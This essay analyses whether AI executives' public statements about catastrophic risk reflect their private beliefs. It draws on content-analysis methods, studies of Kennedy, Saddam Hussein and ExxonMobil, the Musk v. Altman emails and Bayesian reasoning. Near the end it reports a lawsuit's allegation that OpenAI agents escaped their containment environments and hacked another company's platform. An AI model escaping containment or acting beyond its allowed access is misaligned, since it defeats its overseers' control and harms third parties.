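Researchers sometimes apply fixed weights without noticing. Suppose each period contains one safety speech and one podcast. Pooling all the words gives the fall from 8 to 4.8. Averaging the two texts' rates in each period, which gives them equal weight, produces a rise from 7 to 8.25. Because the choice of average can reverse the trend, a study has to state which one it used.

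Fixed weights can't give a single answer when the rates for different audiences move in opposite directions. If the rate rises from 12 to 14 with safety audiences but falls from 2 to 1 with others, weighting by the early audience shares gives an overall rise of 0.8, while weighting by the late shares gives a fall of 0.4. It is then better to report the two audiences separately and give no overall figure.

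A statistical model can handle many speakers and settings at once. A common kind for counts is:

log(expected coded passages) = log(words ÷ 1,000) + speaker + setting + period

Amodei may talk about risk more than Huang in any setting, and everyone may talk about it more at safety summits. The speaker and setting terms account for these differences, so the period term estimates the change over time for a given speaker in a given setting.

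Suppose there are 10,000 words from the executive in each period. His early texts then contain 80 coded passages and his late ones 48, a fall of 40%. When the model accounts for setting, it estimates a rise of about 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 74%. That interval assumes the passages are independent, but warnings tend to cluster, so the true uncertainty is greater. A study would need far more than 128 coded passages to be confident that one person's language had changed.

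The model also needs data in which settings overlap in time. If all of a leader's safety speeches come from 2023 and all his investor events from 2026, no formula can separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the date. A single period term assumes that everyone changed in the same way. Altman's and Amodei's essays moved in opposite directions, so the model should give each speaker a separate trend.

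### Choosing an audience is also a decision

All these methods aim to remove the effect of audience, but there is a good argument against doing so, because executives choose many of their audiences. A chief executive who once spent his time at safety conferences and now spends it with investors has changed his behaviour, even if what he says to each group has stayed the same. On this view, the −4.3 is the most interesting number in the example.

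Removing the effect of setting could even hide a change of mind. An executive who has stopped worrying about catastrophe may turn down invitations to talk about it, but still discuss risk as seriously as the audience expects at the safety events he does attend. His rate of risk language might then stay constant within each setting while his overall rate falls. An analyst using the model would attribute the whole decline to setting, even though a change in his beliefs led him to choose different settings. An executive who grows more worried may instead decide that safety researchers already agree with him and take his warnings to investors, with whom he has usually talked less about risk. His overall rate could then fall because he was more worried.

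Executives don't choose all their audiences, and they rarely choose the subject. Senators decided that the 2023 hearing would be about rules for AI and that the 2025 hearing would be about the AI race. Altman chose to accept both invitations, to include licensing in his opening statement at the first, and to set aside his script at the second after hearing Cruz speak. A company that lists its shares will normally start holding calls with investors, whatever its chief executive thinks about the risk of extinction.

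Researchers can report both the change within settings and the change in the mix of settings. The fall from 8 to 4.8 describes what the public heard, while the rise of 1.1 describes how the executive spoke to a given audience. Recording how each appearance came about would help to interpret the mix. An essay on a personal website is the executive's own initiative, a summit speech is usually an accepted invitation, and court testimony may be compulsory. The executive is responsible for a change in the mix that comes mainly from his essays, but not for one that happens because governments stop holding safety summits. Invitations he declined are the hardest to account for, since they seldom leave any public trace.

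## Does public language reveal private belief in other fields?

Adjusting for audience can show that an executive now speaks differently to the same kind of listener, but not that his beliefs have changed. To check that, researchers need private records to compare with the public ones, and few exist. Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon taped conversations in the White House. American forces in Iraq found about 2,300 tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings and calls. Journalists obtained internal memos on climate change from the oil company Exxon. Public statements were a good guide to private ones in some of these cases but not in others.

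### Inferring beliefs from verbs

Political scientists who can't interview a leader often use operational code analysis, a method of inferring the leader's beliefs about conflict and control from the verbs they use. Scholars developed it to study the Bolsheviks and now use software to count the verbs. The software finds verbs that describe political actions, records whether the speaker's own side or someone else is acting, and classifies each action as hostile or cooperative. According to War on the Rocks, punishments, threats and words of opposition count as hostile, while appeals, promises and rewards count as cooperative.

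The main scores are simple fractions:

- Image of others = (cooperative verbs − hostile verbs) ÷ all verbs, counting only what others do
- Image of self = the same sum for what the speaker and his own state do
- Belief in control = verbs for his own side's actions ÷ all the verbs

Suppose a leader's speeches contain 300 such verbs, 200 for other countries' actions and 100 for his own country's. If 120 of the 200 are cooperative and 80 are hostile, his image of others is (120 − 80) ÷ 200, or 0.20. If 70 of the 100 are cooperative and 30 are hostile, his image of self is (70 − 30) ÷ 100, or 0.40. These two scores range from −1 to +1. His belief in control is 100 ÷ 300, or 0.33. Some versions also weight each verb by its intensity, so that bombing a city counts for more than criticising it.

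These scores describe how a leader talks. Treating them as measures of his beliefs requires assuming, as Dyson (2017) states in a profile of Vladimir Putin, that a political actor's beliefs about the world "are present in their public speech". Anyone who reads an AI leader's essays for signs of what he thinks makes the same assumption, usually without stating it.

Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared Kennedy's public rhetoric during the crisis of October 1962 with his private rhetoric, which was preserved on tape. On 22 October Kennedy told the country that he was imposing a naval quarantine on Cuba. He did not say that the first and loudest calls among his advisers had been for an air strike. Marfleet found that Kennedy himself was belligerent in private at first, so the public speeches alone would have given a misleading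 picture of those early days.

Renshon (2009) also studied Kennedy and reached the more encouraging conclusion stated in his title, *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs*. The two findings are compatible if a leader's speeches reflect his general outlook but not his thinking in a particular week. Neither record is entirely private, since Kennedy controlled the recorder and knew when it was running.

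### Saddam Hussein in public and on tape

In 2014, Dyson and a colleague tested the assumption on Saddam Hussein, a dictator and so the kind of leader whose public statements outsiders trust least. They collected 330,000 words from his speeches and interviews on international affairs between 1977 and 2000, and 58,000 words from his private meetings. Saddam had the meetings recorded partly to keep track of what his ministers promised, and he didn't expect outsiders to hear the tapes.

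The researchers ran both sets of text through the same software. Besides the three verb scores, they measured complexity by comparing words such as "possibility" and "approximately" with words such as "absolutely" and "certainly". They used the scores of 110 world leaders for comparison.

| Score | Average leader (standard deviation) | Saddam in private | Saddam in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of others, all topics | 0.34 (0.19) | 0.11 | 0.14 |
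| Image of self, all topics | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Belief in control, all topics | 0.34 (0.04) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Complexity, all topics | 0.65 (0.04) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Image of others, on the United States | 0.34 (0.19) | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Image of self, on the United States | 0.54 (0.15) | −0.14 | 0.37 |

Across all topics, Saddam's private and public verb scores are close. In both settings he described a more hostile world than the average leader does, and more hostile conduct by his own country. Someone who had only his speeches would have judged his general outlook correctly.

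Saddam Hussein's public and private language matched much less closely when he spoke about the United States. About 57% of the verbs he used for Iraq's own actions were hostile in private, while about 69% were cooperative in public. He also made the Americans sound more hostile in public than he did to his colleagues. A leader who wanted to look like the injured party would talk this way. The researchers called these differences of degree because both of his scores for Iraq's conduct were well below the average leader's. But his verbs went from mostly hostile in private to mostly cooperative in public, which many readers would call a difference in kind. The private material on the United States was only about 7,000 words, so a few meetings could have produced much of the gap.

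The researchers also scored what Saddam said about Iran and Israel, which gave them 16 private-public pairs. In 13 pairs, the two scores were both above or both below the average leader's. Two leaders picked at random would match in this way about half the time, so 13 is better than chance, though the pairs overlap because the "all topics" scores include some of the same speeches. The researchers also counted 13 pairs with scores within one standard deviation of each other, but their published scores seem to support only 12. Three of the other four pairs concern the United States.

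The study has a more serious limitation for research on trends, because it pooled more than two decades of speech into one public score and one private score for each topic. A close match between those scores doesn't show that Saddam's public and private statements changed together. His outlook could have hardened in private in 1985 and in public in 1990, or only in private, and the averages might still have matched.

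### Does simpler speech mean simpler thinking?

Saddam's complexity score was higher in private than in public, by one standard deviation across all topics and by two standard deviations on the United States. He may have simplified his language for public audiences. The private meetings may also have called for different words, since people choosing between options need the word "possibility" more than people giving a speech do.

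The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years on a more general form of this problem. He and his colleagues studied integrative complexity, which trained coders score from 1 to 7. A passage that allows only one view of a subject, such as "AI will cure disease", scores 1. One that recognises several considerations, such as "AI could cure disease, but it could also escape our control", scores about 3. One that explains how the considerations affect each other scores 5 or more. The second example would score higher if it added that the same abilities make both outcomes possible, and that the speed of release should depend on how well people can test for loss of control.

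When politicians' complexity scores change, their thinking may have changed, or they may be managing the impression they make. Tetlock (1981), in *Pre- to Postelection Shifts in Presidential Rhetoric*, tested both explanations on American presidents, who spoke more simply as candidates than in office. If they had been learning about policy, their scores should have risen gradually during the term. Instead the scores jumped soon after they took office, stayed roughly level, and dropped again as re-election approached. Learning doesn't easily explain that pattern, which suggests that candidates simplify on purpose. But new presidents also get new briefings and speechwriters in their first weeks, which could account for part of the jump.

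Other research supports the view that complexity reflects thinking. Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) compared diplomatic messages from crises that led to war, including the 1914 crisis, with messages from crises that ended peacefully, including the Cuban missile crisis. The messages were less complex before the wars, which fits the idea that stress narrows people's thinking. But a government that has already decided to fight might send blunt messages deliberately.

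In an experiment reported in *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on controversial issues after telling some of them that they would have to justify their views to somebody. Those who didn't know that person's views gave more complex thoughts than people who had nobody to answer to. Those who did know tended to move their stated views towards the other person's, and their thoughts were no more complex. An audience can therefore change what people think as well as what they say, depending partly on whether they can guess what the audience wants to hear.

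This makes "he changed his mind" and "he changed his message" harder to separate than they seem. An AI executive who spends three years telling investors about abundance may come to believe what he at first only chose to emphasize. Tetlock and Manstead (1985) doubted that any single experiment could settle which explanation was right in general, because each can be adjusted to fit most results.

The timing of a change in language still helps distinguish learning from impression management. Altman told senators in 2025 that he had grown more wary of regulation as he learned how the world works. Learning of that kind should change his statements gradually. A sudden change in the month when his company's legal or commercial position changed would better fit impression management.

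### ExxonMobil's research and its advertisements

The best-known comparison of a company's private and public words concerns climate change. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company the two formed by merging in 1999. They sorted the documents by how easily the public could see them, from internal memos to "advertorials", paid advertisements in *The New York Times* written like opinion pieces.

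The two researchers counted a passage as acknowledging human-caused warming if it stated or implied that people are the main cause, and as doubt if it described the warming or the human role as uncertain. They then gave each document one overall label. One researcher coded every document, and both coded a random sample of 36 to check their agreement. They gave the same overall label 89% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85.

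| Type of document | Number | Number taking a position | Share of those acknowledging human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. An internal Exxon study from 1979 had reported that, according to the most widely held theory, burning fossil fuels would warm the earth's surface. It predicted "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". In 1997 a Mobil advertorial argued that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

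The figure of 80% depends on a coding rule. Doubt was reasonable in 1980, so Supran and Oreskes disregarded doubts about whether the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about the human role in documents up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reached its conclusions on these two questions in those years. Without this rule, only 17% of the internal documents purely acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61% both acknowledged and doubted it. Even so, about 78% of the internal documents acknowledged it at least in part, compared with 19% of the advertorials.

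A bigger difficulty is that the study compares what Exxon's staff wrote to each other mostly in the 1980s with what the public read mostly in the 1990s and later. All but two of the internal documents are older than the panel's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The later doubt is harder to excuse because the science grew firmer over that time, but the comparison doesn't show what managers were privately writing in 1997. For those years, the company's peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison, and they contradicted advertorials from the same years. But scientists wrote those papers, and they were public, though few people read them.

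### The company's objections

ExxonMobil rejected the findings at once. In a letter that Chemistry World quoted, a company representative wrote that its statements on climate risk had "always been consistent with our understanding of climate science". The company also pointed to sentences in two advertorials that it thought undercut the study. Oreskes and Supran replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that both advertorials were already among the study's 187 documents.

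Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor of communication at Cleveland State University whom ExxonMobil hired to review the study, criticized it in more detail. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* lists her objections. She thought the coders should have been blind to the purpose of the research, whereas Oreskes had declared on Twitter in 2015 that Exxon "of course" misled the public. She also objected that the study treated two companies as one, and that content analysis can't establish how a statement affects readers.

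Her point about blind coding is good, because a high alpha doesn't protect against a bias that both coders share. An advertorial is hard to disguise, but coders with no stake in the result could have checked a sample of passages with the source removed. Even so, the bias would have to be enormous to produce figures of 80% and 12% from similar documents. Supran and Oreskes also published the quotations behind their codes, so the company could have challenged any coding it thought wrong.

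She is also right about effects. The counts show that the documents took different positions, but concluding that ExxonMobil misled the public requires further reasoning about what its managers knew and how readers would have understood the advertorials.

Swarup (2020), ExxonMobil's vice-president for research, argued the company's case in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, which appeared in the same journal as the study. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), the two main complaints were that the study blamed Exxon for advertorials Mobil had published before the merger, and that it covered only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection compiled by the campaign group Greenpeace. Inside Climate News isn't a neutral party, since it first published many of the internal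 memos.

The complaint about the merger was potentially serious because, if the memos came mainly from Exxon and the early advertorials from Mobil, the two companies may simply have disagreed. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, cited a 1983 report in which Mobil's own staff described scientists' concern that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. Mobil's staff also warned of possible restrictions on fossil fuels. Supran and Oreskes added that Swarup hadn't disputed their findings on any of the 187 documents.

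Supran and Oreskes answered the complaint about sampling in an addendum, for which they searched newspaper archives and collected 1,448 advertisements, most of them unrelated to climate. Of those published from 1989 to 2004, 39 took a position on human-caused warming. Among these, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged the warming, compared with 81% and 12% in the smaller original sample. The original sample had therefore exaggerated the contrast a little. Among advertorials from 2000 to 2004, after the merger, 12 of the 16 that took a position expressed doubt, so the doubt hadn't come from Mobil alone.

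### When the advertisements changed

The addendum also describes a change in public language over time, which is closer to the problem with AI leaders. From 2005 ExxonMobil's advertorials mostly stopped doubting human-caused warming and began to acknowledge it. Of the 15 that acknowledged it, 14 only implied it, usually by discussing ways to cut emissions. The company used the word "risk" in 13 of the 15 and did not announce a change of position in any of them.

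In 1982, an Exxon memo described the company's climate research as "in accord with the scientific consensus", but a chart of the advertorials would suggest that the company accepted climate science only in about 2005. Its scientists had by then been convinced for more than 20 years, so the new wording can't have come from a change in their views. It was very probably repositioning by the company.

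It is less clear whether any one person changed his public position. As late as November 2005, Lee Raymond, the chief executive, told a television interviewer that the data were "not compelling", and he may have believed it. His successor, Rex Tillerson, took over in 2006 and accepted that greenhouse gases contributed to warming, but still questioned the climate models. The advertorials could have changed partly because the company had a new chief executive.

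Counting how often a company uses the word "risk" can also mislead. ExxonMobil used the word more as it stopped disputing climate science, often without stating how large the danger was or what caused it. If an AI company uses "risk" more in its posts, it could likewise be more alarmed, or it could just be discussing the subject more vaguely.

### Wording for machine readers

Companies now also write for software. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used the US financial regulator's download records to estimate how often programs rather than people downloaded each company's reports. They then looked at what happened after Loughran and McDonald published their list of negative financial words in 2011.

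Companies with many machine readers cut back on the words in that list relative to words that only the older Harvard list counted as negative. This comparison helps to rule out the possibility that those companies were simply doing better, since they should then have used fewer negative words of every kind. Their executives also sounded more upbeat on calls, as measured by voice-analysis software.

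*Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, an article for financial analysts, reports that executives in general have been talking about as optimistically as at any time in a decade. It attributes this to executives knowing that software analyzes what they say, rather than to a shared positive outlook. Some investors hope that language models will be harder to fool than word lists, since a system that reads the whole sentence shouldn't be misled when an executive replaces "loss" with a synonym. Executives can still change which subjects they discuss and for how long, and a better model can't correct for what they leave out.

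Researchers who study AI leaders could borrow the method by keeping two lists of catastrophe terms, one that published studies have already counted and one that nobody has published. If executives dropped only the published terms, they would probably be avoiding the measurement.

### What carries over to AI leaders

The Saddam study gives some reason to trust public speech about broad, long-held views. Altman and Amodei have both said for years that AI will transform the world, and neither is likely to think it trivial in private. The study gives less reason to trust the balance of a speaker's words on the subject where appearances matter most to him. That subject was the United States for Saddam, and it may well be the danger of their own products for AI leaders.

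ExxonMobil's incentive was also clearer. Doubt about climate science protected its sales, so its public statements erred toward doubt. AI leaders have reasons both to understate and to overstate risk. Frightening the public can bring regulation and a backlash, but a warning also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. An analyst correcting for these incentives wouldn't know whether to assume that leaders are more or less alarmed than they sound.

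Supran and Oreskes could also judge the advertorials against an outside standard, because an international panel had stated what scientists knew in 1990 and in 1995. Nobody has established the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a researcher can't set a rule for what counts as "reasonable doubt" about extinction. An executive who lowers an estimate from 25% to 5% may be responding to evidence, self-interest or both.

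Actions and private messages might be better evidence of belief than public statements. Katagiri and Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. They found that actions shaped American policymakers' views of Soviet intentions more than diplomatic messages did, and that private messages were more precise than public ones. These findings are evidence of what persuaded the White House, which could have been mistaken about Soviet intentions. The private messages were also tactical because they went to an opponent. An executive's private email to a rival or an investor would need the same caution.

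None of these studies shows how to calculate what someone believes from the words they use. Marfleet, Dyson and Supran all compared one set of words with another, and nobody recorded how likely Kennedy thought war was, or what probability Exxon's managers put on dangerous warming. If an AI leader's catastrophe language fell from eight passages per 1,000 words to four, his private estimate of the danger might have halved, stayed the same or risen. A researcher couldn't tell which from Saddam's scores or ExxonMobil's percentages.

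## What would separate a change of mind from a change of message?

What executives say about AI depends on what they believe, what they stand to gain, who is listening and what they are asked. A change in any of these can change what they say.

To tell whether an executive has changed his mind or only his message, an analyst needs evidence that would probably look different in the two cases. The analyst can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how large that difference has to be.

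### How much optimistic talk is worth

Take an executive who used to warn of extinction and now talks mostly about abundance. An analyst considers two explanations, belief change and repositioning, and starts by thinking them equally likely. She reckons that an executive who really had stopped worrying would talk this way 80% of the time. One who was only repositioning would do so 60% of the time, because he might prefer to stop discussing the distant future altogether. The rule is:

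new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence given belief change ÷ probability of the evidence given repositioning)

The odds of a belief change rise from even to 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57%. She has learned very little, because both kinds of executive would probably talk like that.

Then a court releases a message in which he tells an old friend that he no longer expects a disaster. She puts the chance of such a message at 70% if he has changed his mind and 10% if he hasn't. The message is seven times as likely if he has changed his mind, so the odds that he has rise to 28 to 3, a probability of about 90%.

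These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI leader. A more suspicious analyst who started with a 20% chance that the executive's beliefs had changed would reach 70% on the same evidence. In real cases, an executive can also become somewhat less worried and exaggerate the change.

The jump to 90% is justified only if the message is independent of the public talk. If the old friend is thinking of investing in the company, an executive who is repositioning has a reason to tell him what he tells everyone else. Raising the 10% to 50% to account for this gives a final probability of only 65%. If the message is just a forwarded copy of one of his published essays, it adds no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 57%.

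Repeated public statements have the same problem. An executive who decides once to sound optimistic can write ten optimistic essays, and together they provide little more evidence than the first. Treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence would raise the odds from even to about 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

### Private messages from AI leaders

Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's non-profit mission made many private messages between AI leaders public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the early ones online. On 25 May 2015, three months after his blog post on the threat to humanity, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he concluded, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".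 A month later he proposed a laboratory in which "safety should be a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

All this fits what Altman had said in public. But he was also asking for help from a rich man who had been warning about AI for a year, and an opportunist might have written much the same emails. The emails are better evidence that someone could fear AI and build it anyway, which critics often doubt, because Altman's reasoning in May shows how. Founding an AI company is therefore weak evidence of whether the founder fears AI.

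Altman and Musk had discussed a public letter on regulation, and in one of the June emails Altman suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way. The letter would then say something like "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needs. He had already called for regulation on his blog earlier that year, so such a letter would have made his interest in regulation appear months more recent than it was.

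The founders also discussed whom their announcement was for. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wanted it to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and said he would be comfortable with a stronger message. Musk wanted one version for the public and a longer one for recruiting. The opening paragraphs that he and Altman drafted in December don't mention extinction. But in November, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk had told Altman that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". A coder who had only the public text would have missed that Musk's language was more alarmed in private.

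Openness is a clearer case of giving different audiences different reasons. In January 2016 Hassabis complained privately that Musk, Altman and others were praising open-source AI in interviews when the approach was "actually very dangerous". OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told his colleagues that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." In March Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine that also said OpenAI might share less later, but he explained the sharing as what would most benefit the world and didn't mention recruitment.

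Some emails in the archive were not really private. Musk's April 2016 email to his chief of staff, which called powerful technology "a double-edged sword", gave the reaction to Zuckerberg's criticism that *The New York Times* had asked him for. A coder who classified it as private speech would find that it matched his public statements perfectly, because it was itself a public statement.

The dates are the bigger problem for a study of change, because most of the messages that discuss danger come from 2015 to 2018, and Altman's public language changed most visibly from 2023. The exhibits from 2019 to 2023 that The Verge describes are mainly about money, Microsoft and corporate structure. Both sides also chose documents to win an argument about OpenAI's structure. OpenAI (2024) published its selection under the title "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", with some passages blacked out.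 If extinction is missing from Altman's later messages in these documents, the most likely reason is that neither side needed emails about it to make its case.

A diary should be better evidence of belief, since it has no recipient to persuade. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Brockman's journal described hopes of making $1 billion and called the non-profit mission "a lie", and that the judge cited these entries when she refused to dismiss the case. She later accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the entries are about money and structure, and someone who wants a billion dollars can also fear extinction, so they don't show what Brockman believed about AI's risks.

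Sworn testimony raises a different question, which is how far to trust anything a leader says. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him. This is one person's account of one episode. An analyst who gave it weight should trust both Altman's warnings and his reassurances less, which brings the ratios in the calculation closer to one without favouring either explanation.

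Colleagues' impressions fill part of the gap after 2018. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes an unnamed employee of a leading AI company, whom Lovely asked around the end of 2023 whether the founders took extinction seriously. The employee had discussed it privately with "basically everyone relevant" and replied, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." Jacob Coxon made a similar claim under his own name when he left Anthropic, saying that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). These two accounts make it less likely that the fear is an act throughout the industry, but neither shows what a particular chief executive believed in a particular year.

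Leaked internal memos would help for recent years, but a chief executive writing to staff has to keep them motivated and knows the memo may reach a reporter. The trial has probably made future records less candid too, now that AI leaders have seen what a court can publish.

### Warnings that came before the companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can reject the most cynical explanations without private records. He was answering those who think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get governments to shut out smaller rivals. He called all of these explanations "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

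He began with experts who have no AI company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He added people who were willing to give up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and widespread among people who know the field. It is weaker evidence about any one executive, who could use a fear that others sincerely hold to promote a company.

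Alexander's second argument was that the leaders were worried before they had companies. On 27 October 2013 Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject. According to Alexander, Amodei had no job in technology at the time. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said "I mainly work on safety" and worried about an arms race in which companies would let safety slide. "Can we make them cooperate as well?" he asked. "My hope is that we can." He returned to the same problem in his September 2026 essay on slowing down.

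The third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The export ban of June 2026, which critics blamed on Anthropic's own warnings, gives this some support, but companies do sometimes adopt bad strategies.

Critics such as the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, make the opposing case. His *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to possible future harms. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the words of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules, and a few months later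 she pushed to weaken the Act.

That sequence fits his theory, but it doesn't show that the executives' warnings caused the change or that they intended it. He also credits the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety released it, and hundreds of others signed it. His best evidence is Musk's conduct. Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and, according to OpenAI's timeline, started xAI the same month. Still, Altman's 2015 reasoning would also excuse Musk, since someone who fears AI but expects others to keep building it may want to build it too.

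Alexander and Kayser-Bril disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that executives "saw the power" of the story and pushed ahead. A leader who had sincerely feared AI since 2013 could do that too. The early statements are strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell a product, but they don't show whether he or anyone else has since found it useful.

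Early statements are weaker evidence for some leaders than for others. Amodei spoke three years before he joined OpenAI, by the usual account, and eight years before he had a company. Altman already ran a business that invested in start-ups when he published his blog post, and he suggested an AI laboratory to Musk only three months later.

Even a sincere early warning can't establish what somebody believes now. If one in 20 worried people stopped worrying each year, just over half would still be worried after 11 years. Lovely would bet that the founders' statements from a decade ago were close to their real views at the time. He thinks commercial pressure explains most of the later softening, but he allows that their views may have changed as AI developed. Altman's 2015 post is equally consistent with both explanations because it shows only his starting position.

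Critics often base their case on the effects of the warnings. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated. That could be true even if everyone who spread the fear was sincere. The critics have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) found industry insiders and political groups promoting the claim that safety warnings exist to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston agrees that well-funded groups are also working to publicise the risks.

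### What each account predicts

Most of these accounts would leave different traces in a coded corpus.

| Account of a leader | Who would hear most about catastrophe | What would make it rise or fall | His private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| He fears AI and says so | Everyone, including people who dislike hearing it | New evidence about AI | As alarmed as his speeches |
| He uses fear to sell | Investors, customers and recruits | Funding rounds and launches | Calmer than his speeches |
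| He uses fear to shape regulation | Legislators and the press | Bills and hearings | Calmer, with more about rules and rivals |
| He fears AI but plays it down | Hardly anyone | A public backlash, or a bill that would bind his company | More alarmed than his speeches |
| He has stopped fearing AI | Hardly anyone | New evidence about AI | As calm as his speeches |

The last two rows describe almost the same public record, which is why the private column matters so much. The rows about regulation and sincere fear overlap too, because a sincerely frightened leader will also talk to legislators most when they are writing a law.

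Altman's two Senate hearings support different explanations. In 2023 he turned, unprompted, from current risks to future systems, as Kayser-Bril would expect. But the dangers he volunteered in 2025, emotional reliance on chatbots and the loss of privacy, are present harms, and a leader trying to distract attention from those would be unlikely to bring them up.

Lovely proposed an industry-wide test. If talk of extinction served technology companies, their chief executives should all be spreading it, yet most dismiss it. Zuckerberg reportedly asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta later opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules.

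This counts against an industry-wide plot, but the companies don't all have the same interests. A reader commenting on Lovely's article pointed out that rules against open models might benefit a company selling access to closed ones but would hurt a company that depends on open software. If companies use fear to shape regulation, warnings should therefore come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they roughly do. But the people who worried early also chose to work at those companies, so sincere concern could produce the same pattern.

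### The same question in different years

Asking one leader the same question repeatedly removes one of the four influences on his answer. Altman's answers come closest to such a series. In January 2023 he said the worst case was "lights out for all of us," and that November he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In July 2026, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said AI probably wouldn't kill everyone but didn't rule it out.

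All three answers can be true at once. A worst case can be terrible and unlikely, and "probably won't" covers everything from a 1% chance to a 49% chance. Only a number would show whether his estimate had changed, and he wouldn't give one. Amodei also refused to give a number in November 2024, though he gave one both before and after. Refusals need a separate code, because recording Amodei's as low concern would show his concern falling and then rising again when it may not have changed.

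Even numerical estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event over the same period. On the same day, one person could put the chance that things ever go "really, really badly" several times higher than the chance of extinction within ten years.

### Who changed after July 2026?

If several leaders change their language soon after learning the same thing, what they learned is a likely cause. The events of summer 2026 offer a rough test. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and hacked another company's platform, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four advocacy groups brought against leading AI companies. The groups allege that OpenAI took days to notice and that reports of thousands of similar incidents followed at several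 companies.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and cited the July escape as a reason. Two days later, Newsroom America summarized an *MIT Technology Review* report that he and Altman were both urging one. The two rivals had moved in the same direction within two months of the escape, as one would expect if it had changed their minds.

Repositioning also predicts these warnings. The escape gave leaders a reason to be more afraid, but it also gave the public a reason to be angry and governments a reason to act. A chief executive might well want to be seen asking for restraint before somebody imposed it. Altman had a further motive, since the failure would look better for OpenAI as an industry-wide problem. Altman and Musk were also responding to Amodei's essay, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent warnings would have been.

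Altman's earlier remarks make the timing of his statements harder to interpret. In April, hours after a firebomb attack on his home and days after a critical *New Yorker* investigation, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer reported. By the end of July he was saying that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, and in September he warned the United Nations about losing control. An analyst who started the series in July would see a sharp turn after the escape, but starting in April would show that his tone varied from month to month.

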